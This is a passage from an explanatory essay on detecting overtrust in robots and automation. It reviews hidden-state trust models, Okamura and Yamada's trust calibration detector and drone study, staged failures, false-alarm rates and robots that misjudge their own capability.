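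The model also estimates how events change trust. When the robot fails, high trust turns into low trust 71 per cent of the time if the object was easy but only 33 per cent if it was hard. Success with a hard object restores low trust 64 per cent of the time, while success with an easy one never does. The estimates for people with low trust are uncertain because low trust occurred less often.

To check whether the hidden state was trust, Mangalindan and colleagues compared it with participants' own trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated probability of high trust generally rose with the ratings, which is good evidence that behaviour reveals something about trust. But the fitted curve is nearly flat at the top, with a probability of 0.86 at a rating of 6 and 0.88 at a rating of 10. The model therefore distinguishes poorly between moderate and complete trust, which is the distinction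 a detector of overtrust would most need to make.

High trust wasn't a mistake in this experiment either, because participants were right to leave the robot alone unless they could see that an attempt was going wrong. The pair earned 3 points when the robot succeeded, lost 4 when it failed and got nothing if the participant interrupted. Even with hard objects, letting the robot try earned 1.25 points on average.

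The researchers used the model to avoid unnecessary interruptions. In a second experiment, with usable data from 18 participants, the robot asked for help with a hard object unless the estimated probability of high trust was above 0.73. The median score was 84 points, compared with 69 when the robot never asked. Preventing overtrust would require a different policy, in which the robot asked for help when trust was high and the task was beyond its ability.

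Other models differ mainly in the evidence they use. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot clears a table, and the model learns how a person's trust changes when the robot picks up an object, when it fails, and when the person steps in to save a wine glass. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) infers trust from the robot's record, without repeatedly questioning the user, and reports better predictions than earlier models. It represents trust as a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) argues for this approach over networks like OPTIMo, which it says lack a mathematical account of how trust stabilizes over repeated work with the same robot.

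A simple version of such a model counts the robot's successes and failures and gives each a weight. After 60 successes and 40 failures, a person who weights them equally has an estimated trust of 60 per cent. A person who gives successes twice the weight of failures has an estimated trust of 75 per cent, which is 15 points too high. But the robot's record is the same for both people, so estimating each person's weights requires other evidence. The model would also fail to detect a driver's overtrust if it came from a salesman's false claim.

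*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fits a model to people's choices between letting a robot deliver medicine by itself and controlling it by hand. After a successful delivery, high trust always stays high, and low trust becomes high 21 per cent of the time. When the robot denies responsibility for a failure, people tend to blame something else and keep trusting the robot. A model could track this trust accurately without showing that it was no longer justified.

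### Adaptive trust calibration

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, put trust and capability together in a working detector. They define three probabilities. P_auto is the probability that the machine succeeds at a task, P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto, and P_man is the probability that she would succeed by hand. They start from the capability account, under which she overtrusts the machine if P_trust is greater than P_auto. But P_trust is hard to measure, so they replace this with two conditions:

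(P_trust > P̂_man) and (P_man > P_auto)

P̂_man is the user's own estimate of P_man, or her self-confidence. The first condition holds when she thinks the machine is better at the task than she is, and the second holds when she is in fact better than the machine. If she lets the machine do the task, the detector infers that the first condition holds. It then only has to determine whether she would do better by hand, so it never has to measure her trust.

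Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and had to inspect 22 checkpoints for potholes within eight and a half minutes. At each checkpoint, they chose between the drone's automatic inspection and looking at a photograph themselves. They knew people were right about 75 per cent of the time. The automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its accuracy dropped to 50 per cent. An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was.

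The detector issued a cue when a participant chose the automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it at one or more of the previous two checkpoints, so a single odd decision didn't trigger it. Four groups each got a different cue, and a fifth got none. The written cue read, "This choice might not be a good idea." The table gives each group's average results. Sensitivity measures how well the inspections separated damaged road from sound road, with 0 equivalent to guessing.

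| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in storm | Sensitivity in storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% | 0.52 |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% | 0.92 |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% | 0.54 |

Without a cue, people hardly changed their behaviour when the storm came, despite the thunder, poor visibility and falling indicator. Those who got the written message inspected by hand nearly three times as often and had significantly better sensitivity. The other cues had smaller effects, and none significantly increased inspection by hand compared with no cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it referred to the participant's choice, whereas the others only signalled caution.

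The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant, but they were about as large as one would expect. People inspecting by hand in the storm were right about 86 per cent of the time, so inspecting 63 per cent of checkpoints by hand should give about 73 per cent accuracy, and inspecting 22 per cent by hand should give about 58 per cent. The groups each had only 18 to 29 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of this size. Only 116 of the 194 participants were included, because the other 78 flew the drone off the route and ran out of time.

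The results show that a well-worded message can reduce misplaced reliance, but it is less clear whether the message corrected anyone's trust. Participants may just have followed the instruction, and nobody asked them how reliable they thought the drone was. Turning the message off during the storm would help settle this, since people who had learned that the drone was unreliable should keep inspecting by hand. The experiment also doesn't show how much the timing mattered, because no group saw the same message at random moments.

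Some participants may have had a good reason to choose the automatic inspection. Okamura and Yamada expected each inspection to take 10 seconds automatically and 15 by hand, plus 10 seconds to reach the next checkpoint. At that rate, inspecting all 22 checkpoints by hand would take 550 seconds, 40 seconds over the limit. They propose multiplying P_man by a factor that reflects how much a person wants to avoid the manual task, but finding the right factor for each person would take further experiments.

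Because the detector compares the machine with the person, its results can also differ from those of the capability account. A caretaker who finds his way out 95 per cent of the time may think he succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. He correctly believes that the guide robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time at this junction, so he follows it. The detector reports overtrust, although he is wrong only about himself. It gives no warning to the visitor who overtrusts the robot in smoke, because the robot is still more likely than she is to find the way out.

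### Asking for predictions and staging failures

A probe is a small test that reveals what a person expects of a robot before anything important depends on it. The most direct probe is to ask the person to predict how well the robot will perform. Asking how many of the next ten trips through smoke will succeed is more informative than asking whether the next one will. Someone who thinks the robot succeeds 60 per cent of the time and someone who thinks it never fails will both answer "yes" to the second question, but they will give different numbers in answer to the first.

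The questions should also cover what people believe the robot is trying to do. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied how people's beliefs about a robot's capability and intentions relate to trust and to decisions to delegate. A hotel guest might estimate correctly how often a robot reaches the lobby but wrongly believe that it is looking for the safest exit. Asking her only about success rates would not reveal this mistake.

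Probes can alter the trust they measure. A visitor who hears "How often do you think I get lost?" may start to wonder whether the robot is reliable, which could help her if she overtrusts it but do harm if she doesn't. An experimenter can control for this effect by questioning only a random half of the participants, but a robot that has to protect a particular visitor can't.

Researchers can test behaviour directly by staging a harmless failure. A hospital could give the medicine robot a few dummy syringes with the wrong labels and record whether nurses catch them before use, much as Ibrahim and colleagues propose planting errors in a language model's output. One missed error is weak evidence that a nurse never checks, because a nurse who checks half of her syringes would miss it half the time. She would miss three in a row only one time in eight.

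A test of whether staff check syringe labels would identify Anna, who doesn't check and thinks the scanner reads syringes perfectly, and Carla, who knows it doesn't but no longer checks. It would miss Beth, who has the same false belief as Anna but checks every label because of the ward's rules. Asking staff about the scanner's error rate would identify Anna and Beth but miss Carla. A hospital needs both methods to find all three.

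The effect of a staged failure also depends on the task. If Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates apply elsewhere, a staged failure at an easy task would reduce trust more often than one at a hard task, and people might then stop using the robot for work it does well. Nurses would get a more accurate idea of the scanner's weakness from staged failures with handwritten labels than with printed ones.

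The table shows what each method can contribute under the main accounts of overtrust.

| Method | What it can help to detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Changes in trust, and differences between people | Whether the trust exceeds the robot's capability |
| Estimates of the robot's success rate | Overtrust under the capability account, and under the risk account if people also estimate the harm | A person who knows the danger but doesn't check |
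| Braking, checking and gaze | Complacency, and misplaced reliance if the person's alternatives are known | A false belief in someone who is careful anyway |
| Hidden-state model | Rises and falls in trust | Whether high trust is too high |
| Okamura and Yamada's detector | Misplaced reliance | Overtrust in a robot that is still the better option |
| Staged failure | Misplaced reliance and complacency | A false belief in someone who checks by rule |

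Half of Wagner and colleagues' definition of overtrust concerns how much a person could lose. Only direct questions about harm can show whether someone underestimates that loss, because a patient who thinks a fall from a lifting robot would only bruise her behaves just like one who thinks the robot never drops anyone.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from artificial settings. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed work up to November 2022 and found no field studies. Mangalindan and colleagues used a simulated robot, Okamura and Yamada used a simulated drone, and *PPTP* describes real-time monitoring in industry as a promising application.

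### Why most warnings could be wrong

If overtrust is rare, most of a detector's alarms in use can be false, even if it performs well in the laboratory. Suppose that 5 per cent of episodes involve overtrust, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of these but gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 episodes.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
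|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No overtrust | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings are correct, or about 30 per cent. Catching every case of overtrust would raise this share only to 34 per cent, because the 95 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 to 2 per cent would raise the share of correct warnings to 68 per cent.

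Whether 30 per cent is good enough depends on what people do when they get a warning. If they look around for an exit sign, a false alarm delays them by a few seconds. If they leave the robot, each person who is right to leave gains 35 percentage points in their chance of getting out, as the caretaker would in smoke, and each person who should have stayed loses 20, as the visitor would. On average, the 40 correct warnings would then get 14 more people out and the 95 false ones would leave 19 more inside, so the building would be safer without the detector.

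Waiting for repeated evidence reduces false alarms. Under Okamura and Yamada's rule, the detector warns only if it finds a sign of overtrust in the current episode and in at least one of the previous two. If its errors are independent and each person's state stays the same, it would still catch about 77 per cent of overtrust, while its false alarm rate would drop from 10 to 1.9 per cent. About 68 per cent of its warnings would then be right. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a detector that misreads one person's calm face will probably misread it again. The rule also can't help a guest who meets the robot only once.

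A detector could also be used only where overtrust is likely. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 episodes take place in smoke, and these include 40 of the 50 cases of overtrust. A detector that works only in smoke would catch 32 of them and give 6 false alarms, so 84 per cent of its warnings would be right. It would miss 18 cases instead of 10, and the robot would have to be able to recognize smoke.

### Systems that misjudge their own limits

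A robot could avoid estimating trust by warning everyone whenever its capability drops. Wagner and colleagues suggest that a car could tell its driver that it is less certain about a left turn ahead and advise her to switch off the autopilot. This approach can't mistake a calm driver for an overtrusting one, but it depends entirely on the car's estimate of its own capability.

That estimate is least reliable when it matters most, because the fault that makes a system fail can also hide the failure. In the fatal crash of 2016, the car's camera missed a white truck, so the car could have predicted its failure only from some other sign of trouble. Okamura and Yamada suggest calculating P_auto from the machine's sensor models and algorithms, but that calculation can be wrong for the same reason. In their experiment, they controlled the weather and the drone's accuracy, so the detector always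 had correct information about when automatic inspection was the worse choice.

A wrong estimate of the robot's chance of success can make the detector mistake overtrust for distrust. If the guide robot's smoke sensor is blocked, the robot will put its chance of success at 99 per cent when it is really 60. A visitor who trusts it at 95 per cent then appears to trust it 4 points too little. A robot programmed to correct distrust might reassure her while leading her into the smoke.

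Language models present a similar difficulty. Ibrahim and colleagues write that current models can't reliably express how uncertain they are. They also argue that mistakes become harder to detect as systems improve, because the output looks more convincing. A user who has seen few errors would have less reason to check the output and would be less likely to notice an error if she did.

Partly accurate self-assessment can encourage overtrust. Suppose the guide robot makes 100 trips through smoke and fails on 40 of them. It warns the visitor before 30 of those failures and never gives a false warning. On the 70 trips without a warning, it succeeds 60 times, or about 86 per cent, compared with 60 per cent overall, so the warnings are useful. But a visitor who has learned to rely on the warnings may assume that the robot will succeed whenever it gives none. She then overtrusts it by about 14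 percentage points on every trip without a warning, and a detector that uses the robot's own estimate will not flag her overtrust on the 10 trips that fail without a warning.

Detecting these failures requires evidence that doesn't depend on the same sensors. A hospital could compare the robot's estimate with the reading from a ceiling smoke detector, or with the records of other robots that have used the corridor. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have used their Loran-C receiver as an independent check, but they didn't.
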